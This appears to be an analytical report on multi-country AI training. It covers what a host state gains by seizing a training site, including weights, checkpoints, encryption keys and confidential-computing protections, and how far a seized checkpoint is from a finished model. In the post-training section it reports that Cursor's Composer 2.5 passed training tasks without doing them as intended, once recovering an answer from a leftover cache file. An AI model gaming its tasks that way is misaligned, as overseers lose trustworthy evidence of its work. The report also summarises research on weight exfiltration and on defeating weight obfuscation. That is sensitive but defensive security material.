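If the host seizes a site in the middle of a round, with the chips still running, it gets that site's current weights, θₘ, and the matching Adam statistics. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) notes that each copy of the model keeps these statistics from one round to the next. The host therefore needs nothing from the other sites to continue training. In the decoupled system, the software also keeps a copy of the weights in the ordinary memory of the servers beside the chips and updates it after every step.

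Whether the host also gets the shared weights and the outer momentum depends on the version. Under Streaming DiLoCo, each site stores both, so the host gets five numbers per weight instead of three, or 20 TB instead of 12 TB in the illustrative run, although each fragment dates from a slightly different step. The decoupled system keeps the shared weights and momentum in the synchronizer, which runs on separate machines without accelerators and has one section for each learner. The project could put all of those machines in a country it trusts.

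A host without the last shared weights would lose little. Its own weights are at most H steps away from that version and lack only the other four sites' updates since then. With H = 500, those updates are equivalent to at most 400 steps of the whole run, out of about 389,000. The completion cost of catching up is therefore about 0.001, and the seized site could do the work in 11 hours. With H = 24, it would need about half an hour. If the host has the shared weights and goes back to them, it loses at most one round, which it could repeat in 14 hours with H = 500.

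This arithmetic assumes that a copy cut off from the others can keep training normally, and there is good evidence that it can. Douillard and colleagues simulated a bad network by randomly discarding updates. A worker whose update was lost kept training from its own weights. Even when half of all updates were lost and the workers trained on different kinds of text, the final perplexity was only 2.1% worse. They also found that a single worker learned faster with DiLoCo than with ordinary training. A host without the outer momentum could start it at zero, or drop the outer optimizer and train in the usual way.

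The decoupled system relies on the same property for repairs. When a learner has been away too long, it asks a healthy one for its weights and Adam statistics and rejoins the run with those. One site's copy is thus enough to restart another. (This also means that a site whose staff had erased the weights could get them back from a peer, if the project had not yet locked it out.)

A seized site should avoid the instability that stale copies have caused in some experiments, because it no longer has any updates to merge. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), two runs with 1.5 billion weights diverged after roughly 500 and 900 steps when updates arrived five steps late and the weights were not divided into fragments. The loss spiked when the software merged the late updates.

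The host mainly lacks the rest of the training run, and how much of that it needs depends on how far training had got. The project keeps its own copies of the model. Its software handles a seizure like a hardware failure, and the other four sites can continue training at 80% of the original speed. Cutting the link stops the host from receiving further updates, but the weights already on its soil stay there.

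### More countries, more places to take the model from

When every site holds a full copy, each additional host country gives another government the chance to obtain the entire model. If each of n host states has an independent probability p of seizing its site with the weights intact, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2%, that is 2% for one country and almost 10% for five. The probabilities would not be independent, since a crisis that led one government to seize its site might well push others to do the same. The least reliable host is also a greater concern for the project than the average one.

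Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, rejects full copies for the same reason when strangers train a model together over the internet. His company, Pluralis, has a commercial interest in this argument because it wants to sell access to models that no participant can copy. The argument is still correct, and it applies more strongly to a government that controls the building.

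A multi-country project could also limit each site to one stage of the model. The main drawback is that each border would carry about 1.2 terabits a second in each direction, uncompressed, compared with 8 gigabits a second or less for full copies using 4-bit numbers. That would take three 400-gigabit optical channels each way, which a project with billions of dollars could lease or build, though not on every route. The distance would slow training only slightly. If a signal takes 50 milliseconds to cross each of four borders, the trip forward and back adds 0.4 seconds to a 20-second step, provided the sites keep enough batches in progress at once.

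Boundary transforms would slow training only slightly, since they lengthened it by 1.6% in tests by Long and colleagues on small models. But they do not reduce what a host holds if its site keeps the same stage throughout.

Splitting the model's layers into stages, one per site, also makes the run more fragile. Losing one of five stages stops the whole run, whereas a run with full copies at five sites can continue without one of them. To continue after losing a site, the project would need a second copy of each stage in another country, either running or saved to disk. If the same five countries kept those spares, each would hold two stages, and seizing one site would give the host state two fifths of the layers instead of one fifth.

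## Stored checkpoints, their copies and their encryption keys

Even a project that trusted every host would want spare copies of its stages, because machines fail often. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, cites evidence that the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the illustrative run, with its 15,400 chips, would stop about every 3.3 hours. When the sites hold different stages, a stop at one site stops them all, and training has to resume from the last checkpoint.

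Saving too often also wastes time. Suppose each save holds up training for δ seconds and failures come M seconds apart on average. Saving every T seconds costs a share δ/T of the run. Repeating lost work costs about T/2M, since a failure falls on average halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest at

T = √(2δM)

For the illustrative run this is 11.5 minutes if δ is 20 seconds. *SPARe* gives a version that also counts restart time. If each restart takes half an hour, the result is about 13 minutes, so restart time hardly affects the choice.

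Engineers often save less frequently than that. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on a cluster of 504 GPUs. During the main phase the software saved a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes, about three times the interval given by the formula. In two later phases, which used longer texts, the intervals were 3.3 and 1.4 hours. The log contains 23 abnormal stops, which lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each.

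For a host state, a checkpoint that is a few hours old is almost as useful as the live weights. Repeating two hours of a 90-day run takes about 0.1% of the run's total compute. Even if the latest complete checkpoint is a week old, the host has to repeat only about 8% of the run, which would take one of the five sites 35 days. Staff can destroy the live weights by cutting the power in time, but the host loses very little if it can read the stored copies.

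### How the parts of a checkpoint fit together

No single chip holds the whole model, so in sharded checkpointing each chip's process writes its own part of the weights and optimizer state, in parallel with the others. PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint, part of the most widely used training framework, and Orbax, a library for Google's JAX framework, work this way. Both can also copy the state into ordinary server memory first, then write it to disk in the background while training continues.

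*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights at about 840 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per weight, as in the illustrative run. A sharded save of that model takes 5 to 10 seconds, while one that makes every process wait takes 30 to 60 seconds. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) mentions hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint, each containing only a fragment of the state.

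A metadata file records how the fragments fit together. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's system for saving checkpoints. Each process writes one file for its weights, one for its optimizer state and one for small items such as the state of the random number generator. Some processes also record how far they have read in the training data. A single global metadata file lists, for every piece of every matrix, the matrix's name, the piece's position within it, and the file and byte at which the piece begins. With this system, 8,960 GPUs saved a model of 405 billion weights in 51 seconds, and training paused for only 0.6 seconds.

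A host with uncooperative staff would therefore look for the metadata file first. Someone could quickly delete it, but that probably wouldn't delay the host for long. The file does not change during a training session, so a copy from any earlier checkpoint of that session would work. Without a copy, engineers could still work out much of its contents from the training code and the file sizes.

The host would also want to load the checkpoint onto a different number of chips, which developers need to do so often that they have automated it. ByteCheckpoint compares the global file with the new arrangement of chips, and each process then reads only the pieces it needs. ByteDance previously ran separate conversion jobs, which took about half an hour on average when a training run had to resume on a new arrangement.

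*Universal Checkpointing* (2024) stores every matrix whole, with metadata that maps its parts to any arrangement of chips. If a run divides its matrices into slices among countries, the site that assembles the whole matrices has to collect slices from all the others, and that site's host state could then take the full model.

### What one site holds under each replication policy

Checkpoint software normally writes all its files to one storage location. If a project split the illustrative model into five stages and kept this default, the country hosting that storage would have every layer, however the project had divided the chips. To avoid this, the project has to decide where each part of a checkpoint is stored and who gets a copy.

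The most restrictive policy is to keep each stage only on the disks of the site that trains it. A host that seizes the site then gets 2.4 TB of training state, a fifth of the model, but the project loses its only copy of that stage. *All is Not Lost* (2025) proposes replacing the missing stage with a weighted average of its neighbours and continuing to train until the model recovers. The method fails if two adjacent stages are lost together. It is not known whether it would work for a block of 20 layers in a model with a trillion weights.

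Other systems keep recent copies in memory, because writing to distant disks is slow. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes Gemini (unrelated to Google's models of that name), which stores each machine's checkpoint in the CPU memory of another machine. If both machines are at the same site, a seizure gives the host no additional layers from the copy, but the project loses both copies. If the second machine is in another country, each site holds another site's stage as well as its own. The survey also recommends keeping copies on disk, because memory is unsuitable for long-term storage.

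A site could also run a duplicate of its neighbour's stage, updated at every step, so that it could take over immediately if the neighbour failed. The host would again get two fifths of the layers, in an unbroken block of 40. To keep the duplicate current, the site would have to repeat the neighbour's calculations or receive its updates over the network, which would add a lot of computation or network traffic.

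Erasure coding protects the run by storing combinations of the data instead of copies, so no site gets a second readable stage. *ECRM* (2021), which applies it to recommendation models, gives the storage needed as (k + r)/k times the original, compared with twice the original for a full copy. Here k is the number of data pieces in a group and r is the number of extra pieces.

In the illustrative run, each site could split its 2.4 TB into four 0.6 TB pieces and also store a 0.6 TB parity piece, the sum of one piece from each of the other four sites. If one site were lost, the others could recover everything on it by subtracting the pieces they still have from the sums. This would raise total storage from 12 TB to 15 TB. A host that seized one site would have that site's own stage and, for each position in the parity piece, the sum of four unknown numbers.

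The surviving sites can rebuild the lost stage by passing a running total from site to site, with a random number added to hide it. The country that takes over the stage then learns only that stage. If the sites instead sent all their pieces to one place, that place would receive the whole model.

The most convenient policy is to put a complete checkpoint in an object store (a storage service for large files) in every region. Any site could then restart any part of the run. The cross-border traffic is small, less than 1 gigabit a second into each site for one checkpoint a day. But every host state would have the complete model in its territory, as in a run with full copies.

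The table compares the policies for the illustrative run, divided into stages. The storage figures count the latest checkpoint but not the live state in the chips.

| Policy | Layers the host can read | Stored at the site | What the project has left after losing the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own stage on local disks | 1/5 | 2.4 TB | no copy of that stage |
| The same, plus a copy in memory on site | 1/5 | 4.8 TB | no copy of that stage |
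| Copy of a neighbour's stage in memory | 2/5 | 4.8 TB | a recent copy |
| Running duplicate of a neighbour's stage | 2/5 | 4.8 TB | a current copy, ready to run |
| Erasure-coded pieces | 1/5 | 3.0 TB | enough pieces to rebuild the stage |
| Full checkpoint in every region | all | 12 TB | four full copies |
| Full encrypted checkpoint in every region, keys abroad | 1/5, from the live stage | 12 TB | four full copies, if it has the keys |

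### Fast recovery against small losses

Fast recovery saves a large run a lot of time. On the Solar Open cluster, loading the checkpoint and data after a restart took 33 minutes on average. If the illustrative run took that long to recover from every failure, it would spend about a seventh of its time restarting.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a recovery time of 88 seconds on 64 GPUs for a system that kept checkpoints in memory and had spare machines partly prepared. That would reduce the loss to under 1%, but it would still be too slow for the largest clusters. The paper cites a projection of one failure every 0.23 hours for a job with 131,072 GPUs. At that rate, 88-second recoveries would take up about 10.6% of the time.

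The Leto system speeds up recovery by keeping the working weights in memory that belongs to a separate program. If the training process crashes, the weights survive and a second process is ready to continue with them. In its developers' tests on up to 72 GPUs, training recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpointing systems. This design also creates a risk if a site is seized. An operator abroad would no longer clear the weights from the chips by shutting down the training process, and whoever controlled the building might find everything ready to resume.

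The conflict is limited, though, because nearly all failures affect one machine or a few, and copies in the same hall are enough to recover from them. Those copies contain layers that the host would get anyway by seizing the site. The project needs a copy abroad only in case it loses a whole site, which should be rare enough that an hour's delay would be acceptable. It can keep fast, readable copies on site and protect the foreign ones with erasure coding or encryption. Projects that use the same policy for local and foreign copies expose far more than they need to.

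### Weights on site for other reasons

Many checkpoints stay in storage long after the run has passed them. Researchers use them to study how a model develops, and engineers go back to one when the loss suddenly rises. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance keeps all its checkpoint files so that it can trace what happened during training. After a certain age, the files move from solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks but keep the same path. Wiping only the solid-state drives would therefore leave the older checkpoints intact.

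Storage use on the Solar Open cluster rose from about 450 to 963 TB in 55 days, mainly because of checkpoints. At 1.3 TB each, nearly 400 of the 523 checkpoints that Lablup counted in that period would fit in the increase. Orbax can keep every checkpoint or only the latest few, and it can also permanently keep checkpoints at a fixed interval of steps. If the illustrative project kept one full checkpoint a day, it would have almost 1,100 TB by the end, or 180 TB if it kept only the weights at 16 bits.

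Old versions of a stage are of little use to a host that already has the current one, but they matter more if the project has moved stages between countries. A site that now trains layers 1 to 20 may have an archive from a month ago, when it trained layers 21 to 40. Its host would get both sets of layers, which is more of the model than the site's current assignment suggests. Boundary transforms are meant to stop such pieces from fitting together.

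Evaluation creates complete copies too. Over six months, ByteDance's platform converted checkpoints to a new layout 19,844 times to test models, 13,080 times to move them to another stage of development, and only 1,870 times to resume pre-training. The counts include image and video models, but they show how often checkpoints leave the machines that made them.

Testing the model requires all its layers, but they fit on a few machines. The illustrative model's 2 TB of weights would fit in the chip memory of two servers like those used for Solar Open. A project that trains across five countries could therefore still leave a complete copy in one of them when it tests the model to measure progress. It could prevent this by testing only in a country it trusts, or by running the tests through the same five stages, which takes time away from training.

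A site may also be serving earlier, finished models to customers. The servers that answer users' questions hold the model weights, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They study an attacker who controls such a server and smuggles the weights out, hidden in ordinary answers. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of traffic a day, they estimate that their verification checks would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

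Such checks would hinder a host that wanted to take the weights quietly before an open seizure, but they can't stop a state from openly seizing the site and copying the disks. The older model would be ready for use, with no further training needed. If it were only one generation behind, it might be worth much more to the host than a fifth of its unfinished successor. Dividing the new run more carefully would not change what the host gains from the older model.

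### Who holds the keys

Encrypting the stored files would make most of these copies useless to the host. A storage system typically encrypts each file with its own random key, then encrypts that key with a master key held in a special device or a separate key service. Nobody can find a 256-bit key by trying the possibilities, so whether the host can read the files depends on where the keys are and who can use them.

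A master key kept in the same building as the checkpoints gives weak protection, even inside a tamper-resistant device. The host state may not need to open the device if it can make a staff member log in. If the key service is in another country, the machines must request a file's key before they can read the file, and the project can refuse those requests after a seizure. But keys already issued may still be in the machines' memory.

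The site can also write checkpoints that it cannot read. Public-key encryption uses one key to encrypt and a different one to decrypt. If the machines hold only the encryption key and the project keeps the decryption key abroad, the host cannot read a checkpoint once it has been written. The site then needs permission from abroad to restart from disk, but this would rarely be necessary because most failures can be recovered from using copies in memory.

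Several countries can share control of the decrypting key, so that no single one can use it or block its use. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing as one way to do this for its proposed international project. The method hides the key k as the constant term of a polynomial. With nine founding members and a two-thirds rule, any six must be able to recover the key, so the polynomial has degree five:

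f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₅x⁵

The other coefficients are random, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Each country receives the value of f at a different point. Six countries can combine their points to recover the polynomial and therefore k. Five countries together learn nothing about k, because their points are compatible with every possible key. Sharing a short key is much easier than sharing the weights, because each country's share of 2 TB of weights would also be 2 TB.

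The threshold works well for a finished model in storage. It is harder to use during training, because six governments cannot meet every time a site needs to restart. In practice, computers would approve routine requests automatically. A host that concealed its takeover for an hour might then get one more approval, and with it the key to a recent checkpoint. The project could reduce this risk by giving every checkpoint its own key and releasing keys only for the stage that the site already holds.

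Encryption also lets a site erase a large archive almost instantly. Overwriting a petabyte takes many hours, but if all copies of its key are gone, nobody can read the data. A site could delete its keys when guards raise an alarm or when it loses contact with the project for a set time. False alarms are certain over a long run, since cables break and guards make mistakes. If the other countries can restore the key from their shares, a false alarm causes only a delay, but a project that kept no shares elsewhere would risk destroying its model.

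### Weights in active use

Chips have to decrypt the weights before training on them, because the circuits that multiply need the actual numbers. Cryptographic methods that avoid this step are far too slow at this scale. A host state that seizes a running site therefore has the weights in readable form somewhere in the machines, although they may be difficult to reach.

Confidential computing tries to make keys and decrypted data hard to reach while a machine is using them. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that even the machine's operating system can't read. It can also issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of what is running inside the TEE. A key service abroad can require this attestation before it releases a key. NVIDIA has built such protection into its data center GPUs since the Hopper generation.

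Earlier protected areas, in ordinary processors, are too small and slow for large models. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) tested a cut-down, four-layer language model. It produced 17.4 words or word fragments a second on an unprotected GPU, but only 1.8 inside the protected area of an Intel processor. Splitting the work between the GPU and the protected area raised the rate to 8.4. The design assumes that the attacker has an ordinary user's access and cannot break into the protected area, but a host state could try far more than that.

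Researchers with physical possession of the machines have repeatedly defeated these protections. In December 2024 a European team published BadRAM, which broke the guarantees of AMD's protected virtual machines, and AMD issued firmware updates in response. Battering RAM and WireTap followed around the beginning of October 2025 and affected server processors from Intel and AMD. At the end of that month, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, which worked on newer systems from both companies and also undermined the attestations that NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode relies on.

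In response to the 2025 findings, Intel and AMD said their products were not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said that physical security around the machines reduced the risk. This is reasonable advice for a company that rents servers in a guarded building, but in a seizure the guards work for the attacker. The published results do not show that anyone has copied a frontier model out of a protected GPU. But the manufacturers do not promise protection against a building owner with laboratories and plenty of time, and a project would be unwise to assume it.

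Another approach is to disguise the weights before they reach an untrusted GPU. A small protected processor applies the disguise, the GPU does the heavy multiplication on the altered numbers, and the protected processor corrects the result. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues examined several schemes that reorder or rescale the columns of a matrix, or add a simple pattern to it. They showed that the original columns remain recognisable after these changes, and used this to reverse the disguise.

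The models they rebuilt averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% for an attacker who had the undisguised weights and 63% for one who started from a public model without the disguised weights. They then designed a stronger scheme that mixes both rows and columns. Under the same attack, accuracy fell to 62%, so the disguised weights no longer gave the attacker any advantage on average. They did not adapt the attack to the new scheme, and they do not claim that it is secure in general.

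These results apply only partly to a seized training site. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights, and every model tested was a modified version of a public model, which the attacker used as a reference. A frontier model trained from scratch has no public original, which should make the attack harder. However, the attacker might be able to use an old, unencrypted checkpoint from the site's archive as the reference instead.

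Speed is the more immediate obstacle. In a test of the stronger scheme on one block of a small language model, the GPU calculated for only 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent moving data and undoing the disguise. That is too slow for a training run, which would also have to update the disguised weights at every step.

### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Ukraine was in a comparable position when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. It had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil, most of them for its 176 intercontinental missiles. The smaller tactical weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. Moscow kept the missiles' launch codes, so Ukraine could guard the missiles and refuse to hand them over but could not fire them.

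Few analysts expected the codes to lock Ukraine out indefinitely, because it had missile factories, skilled engineers and physical control of the bases. Analysts at the time commonly estimated that it would need about 12 to 18 months to establish its own control of the weapons. Others doubted that it could keep them working for long, because only Russian plants provided the maintenance the warheads needed. Neither view was tested, because Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to give up the warheads in return for compensation and security assurances. The Budapest Memorandum set out the assurances that December, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

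A host with protected chips that still contain the weights would be in much the same position as Ukraine was with the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory. It would have the weights in its possession, and the chips' protections would have to withstand its engineers for as long as they kept trying. An encrypted checkpoint with no key in the country is better protected, because a skilled technician could not unlock it by rewiring the disk.

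Delay also reduces the value of what the host holds, because training methods keep improving. The host would have less to bargain with than Ukraine did, because it could return a disk and keep a copy, which Ukraine could not do with a warhead.

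## How far an unfinished checkpoint is from a usable frontier model

Suppose the host state seizes a complete, readable checkpoint part-way through pretraining. The model already predicts text almost as well as the finished one would, but it is still far from being able to answer questions or write software reliably. To get there, the host would have to finish pretraining and then do a separate round of training, called post-training. Meanwhile, other companies keep releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the seized model has to beat the ones available when it is ready.

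### Loss during the run

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs. Engineers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The estimated values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to D, so the last term, B/D^β, also shows how loss falls as compute grows. Doubling the compute shrinks that term by about 18%.

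For the illustrative run, with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the law gives these losses:

| Share of the tokens | Predicted loss | Above the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.872 | 3.9% |
| 25% | 1.838 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1.818 | 0.9% |
| 70% | 1.809 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1.801 | 0 |

The team's runs were far smaller than this one, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its values to the third decimal place. A gap of 0.9% is also more significant than it looks, because closing it takes as much compute as all the training up to that point.

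Each row is for a complete run of that length. A checkpoint from halfway through a longer run is worse than the table shows, because the learning rate has not yet dropped.

### Why the end of the run matters so much

The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. A high rate allows fast progress, but the weights keep overshooting their best values. When the rate is lowered, the weights settle closer to those values and the loss drops. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that Hoffmann's team fitted its scaling law to runs that had completed their schedules. The law therefore gives inaccurate predictions for checkpoints from the middle of a run.

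The most common learning-rate schedule follows half a cosine wave, usually down to a tenth of the peak rate. At 70% of such a run, the rate is still about 29% of its peak. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, holds the rate constant after a short warm-up and lowers it only in the last 10 to 20% of the steps. Luo and colleagues used their own formula to search for the best schedule and found a similar one, with a slightly lower final loss.

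Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, give a simpler formula for the loss at any step s:

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, which is roughly the distance the weights have travelled. S₂ measures how far the rate has come down. It adds up a running quantity m, which grows with every reduction in the rate η and then fades:

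mᵢ = λmᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ)

With λ = 0.999, a reduction takes effect over roughly the next thousand steps. This matches the team's observation that the loss kept to its earlier path for a while after the rate changed direction.

For a model with 594 million weights and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, the equation for the loss was L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.55) − 0.411·S₂. It was fitted to runs of 20,000 steps and predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with an average error of about 0.2%.

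A run of 60,000 steps might hold the learning rate constant for the first 80% and then lower it steadily to zero. For such a run, the formula gives a loss of 2.788 at the halfway point, 2.761 at 70%, 2.752 at 80% and 2.669 at the end. The loss falls by 0.083 over the last fifth of the tokens, more than twice as much as over the 30% before it. If the rate had stayed at its peak throughout, the run would have ended at 2.737, so the decay lowers the final loss by about 2.5%.

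*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports almost the same figure, a constant improvement of 2.45%. Its experiments used models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. If the figure carried over to the illustrative run, the decay would lower the loss by about 0.044, while the second half of the tokens lowers it by only 0.017.

The host can start lowering the learning rate as soon as it has the checkpoint, instead of following the project's schedule. In the example, a host that seized the model at 70% and spent another 10% of the run on the decay would reach a loss of 2.688, which is 0.7% above the complete run's. Starting from 50% would leave the loss 1.6% above. At the illustrative site, a decay over 10% of the run takes 45 days, a third of the time needed to finish pretraining as planned from 70%.

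Nobody has published a test of the formula at a trillion weights, and the shortcut works less well if the host lacks good training text. If the host wanted to continue pretraining after the decay, it would have to raise the learning rate again, and the formula predicts that the loss would then rise for a time, so a sensible host would keep the original checkpoint.

### Test scores from published checkpoints

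Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide large changes in a particular skill. A few developers have published checkpoints from the middle of their runs, which lets others test what those models could do at each point.

The best-known early example is Pythia, a 2023 family of models with up to 12 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, with 154 checkpoints for each model. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, the group found a link between how often a term occurred in the training text and how well the model answered questions about it, but the link appeared only after about 45% of the run. A model's loss can therefore already be small while the model is still learning to use what it has read.

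Progress on broad tests is usually more gradual. TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, averaged about 50% on seven tests of common sense after training on one trillion tokens and about 53% after three trillion.

Some of a model's abilities can improve sharply near the end of the run. Ai2, an American research institute, trained its OLMo 2 7B on about 4 trillion tokens, then on a selection of higher-quality text with plenty of mathematics while lowering the learning rate to zero. This last phase, often called midtraining, used about 150 billion tokens, or 4% of the total. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 24% to 67.5%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from about 60% to 64%. Ai2 changed the text and the learning rate together, so their effects can't be separated using these scores. A host that seizes a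 checkpoint from just before this phase may find it much weaker at mathematics than it would be after a few more days of training.

Ai2 released its next generation of models in November 2025, along with their intermediate checkpoints, training data and logs. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the base model with 32 billion weights scored more than ten points higher on mathematics and coding than other fully open models of its size. On multiple-choice questions about science and other subjects, it scored about the same as the OLMo 2 model of that size. The gains again came mostly in skills that depend on the choice of training text.

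### What follows pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of similar questions. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. It uses the same procedure as pretraining but far less text, so it needs little compute.

Reinforcement learning takes more. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, trained a coding model this way. The software gives the model a task and collects a group of separate attempts. In each one the model can read files, edit them and run commands, and the software then scores the result. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

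Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

where the mean is over the group. The update makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Most of the machinery exists to produce the attempts. Cursor ran them in separate virtual computers, with hundreds of thousands per cluster, and a host that seized a pretraining site would find nothing of the kind there.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. Some argue that it mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, the model would solve nearly as many problems without it, given repeated attempts. Cursor found that both the average score and the best score from several attempts improved during reinforcement learning, which suggests that its model also learned to solve new problems. The host would therefore need good tasks and enough compute for post-training,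 even if the seized base model is strong.

Starting from a better base model does improve the results of reinforcement learning. Cursor's team took a smaller model, continued its pretraining on code for three different lengths of time, and then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. Versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. A host that cut pretraining short would thus end up with a weaker model, though the experiment covers only one small model and only coding.

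Developers also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it for misuse and adjust how it communicates. A state could skip the refusal training, and might want to, but it could not safely skip the work on reliability. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model found ways to pass training tasks without doing them as intended. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, it once recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor's staff found such cases with monitoring tools and had to keep watching for more.

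Post-training also changes where the weights are. Cursor generated its attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe, and each cluster assembled the full, current model from a chain of compressed updates. An update for a model with a trillion weights was only a few gigabytes. A project that had split pretraining among five countries could lose the protection of that split within days if it generated attempts in all of them. A state that waited until then to seize its site would get a complete model with pretraining finished.

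### Post-training's share of the compute

Published figures for post-training compute relative to pretraining vary widely. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 147,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning and related work behind R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. That was about 5% of the 2.79 million chip-hours used to train R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3. In December 2025 the company said it had spent more than 10% of the pretraining cost on post-training for V3.2. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

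Cursor is at the high end for the share of compute spent after the base model. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original developer's. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5. Both figures come from Cursor and include continued pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning.

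In the illustrative run, a host that seizes the checkpoint at 70% of pretraining needs 135 days to finish the remaining 30% on the seized site alone. Post-training takes additional time.

| Post-training on the scale of | Compared with pretraining | Days at the site | Total after the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 23 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10% | 45 | 180 |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 450 | 585 |
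| Composer 2 | 300% | 1,350 | 1,485 |

The last two rows overstate what a host would need, because a percentage depends on the size of the base, and Cursor's base was small in compute terms. But reinforcement learning takes more compute on a larger model, because every token of every attempt passes through all the weights in use. Cursor's base uses 32 billion weights per token, while the illustrative model uses a trillion, about 31 times as many.

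One check on this is Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Data Phoenix reports that Ai2 extended its reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 chips. The model gained more than 5 points on competition mathematics, 4 on logic puzzles and more than 20 on following instructions. The illustrative site's 3,100 chips could do the same training in a day and a half on a model of the same size, or in about 47 days on a model with a trillion weights. A budget of 10% is therefore a reasonable minimum for a host that wants a competent general model.

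None of these figures includes failed experiments. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. A host that seized the weights would not have to repeat the pretraining experiments, but its engineers would still have to run their own for post-training, on a model they did not design.

### Systems built on someone else's base

DeepSeek's R1 was an early demonstration of how much post-training can improve a base model. V3 solved 39% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and R1 solved 80%, about the same as OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek made both models and knew the base thoroughly.

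Prime Intellect, an American company, built INTELLECT-3 from the version of GLM-4.5-Air that the Chinese developer Z.ai had published without post-training. It trained this base for about two months on 512 chips and released the result in November 2025. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on the same competition, compared with 84.6% for Z.ai's finished version. This is the closest public parallel to a host with a complete set of pretrained weights, although the model uses only about 12 billion of its weights per token.

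Cursor's models show what a larger effort can achieve. The company based Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued pretraining the model on mostly code, then trained it on long documents and a small set of coding examples, and finished with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
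|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |

Cursor drew CursorBench from its own engineers' work, so its model is likely to do well there. On the last test, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 using its own testing software, which would make the gain very small. The evidence for Composer 2.5 is better because an outside organisation, Artificial Analysis, tested it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on that organisation's index of coding agents.

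The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If Cursor's compute shares use the same accounting, the company added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations for Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. The illustrative site could perform those operations in 65 and 123 days respectively. A host could therefore ignore the seized checkpoint, download an open model and use the site to specialise it. For coding, that might produce a near-frontier system sooner than the host could finish pretraining the seized model.

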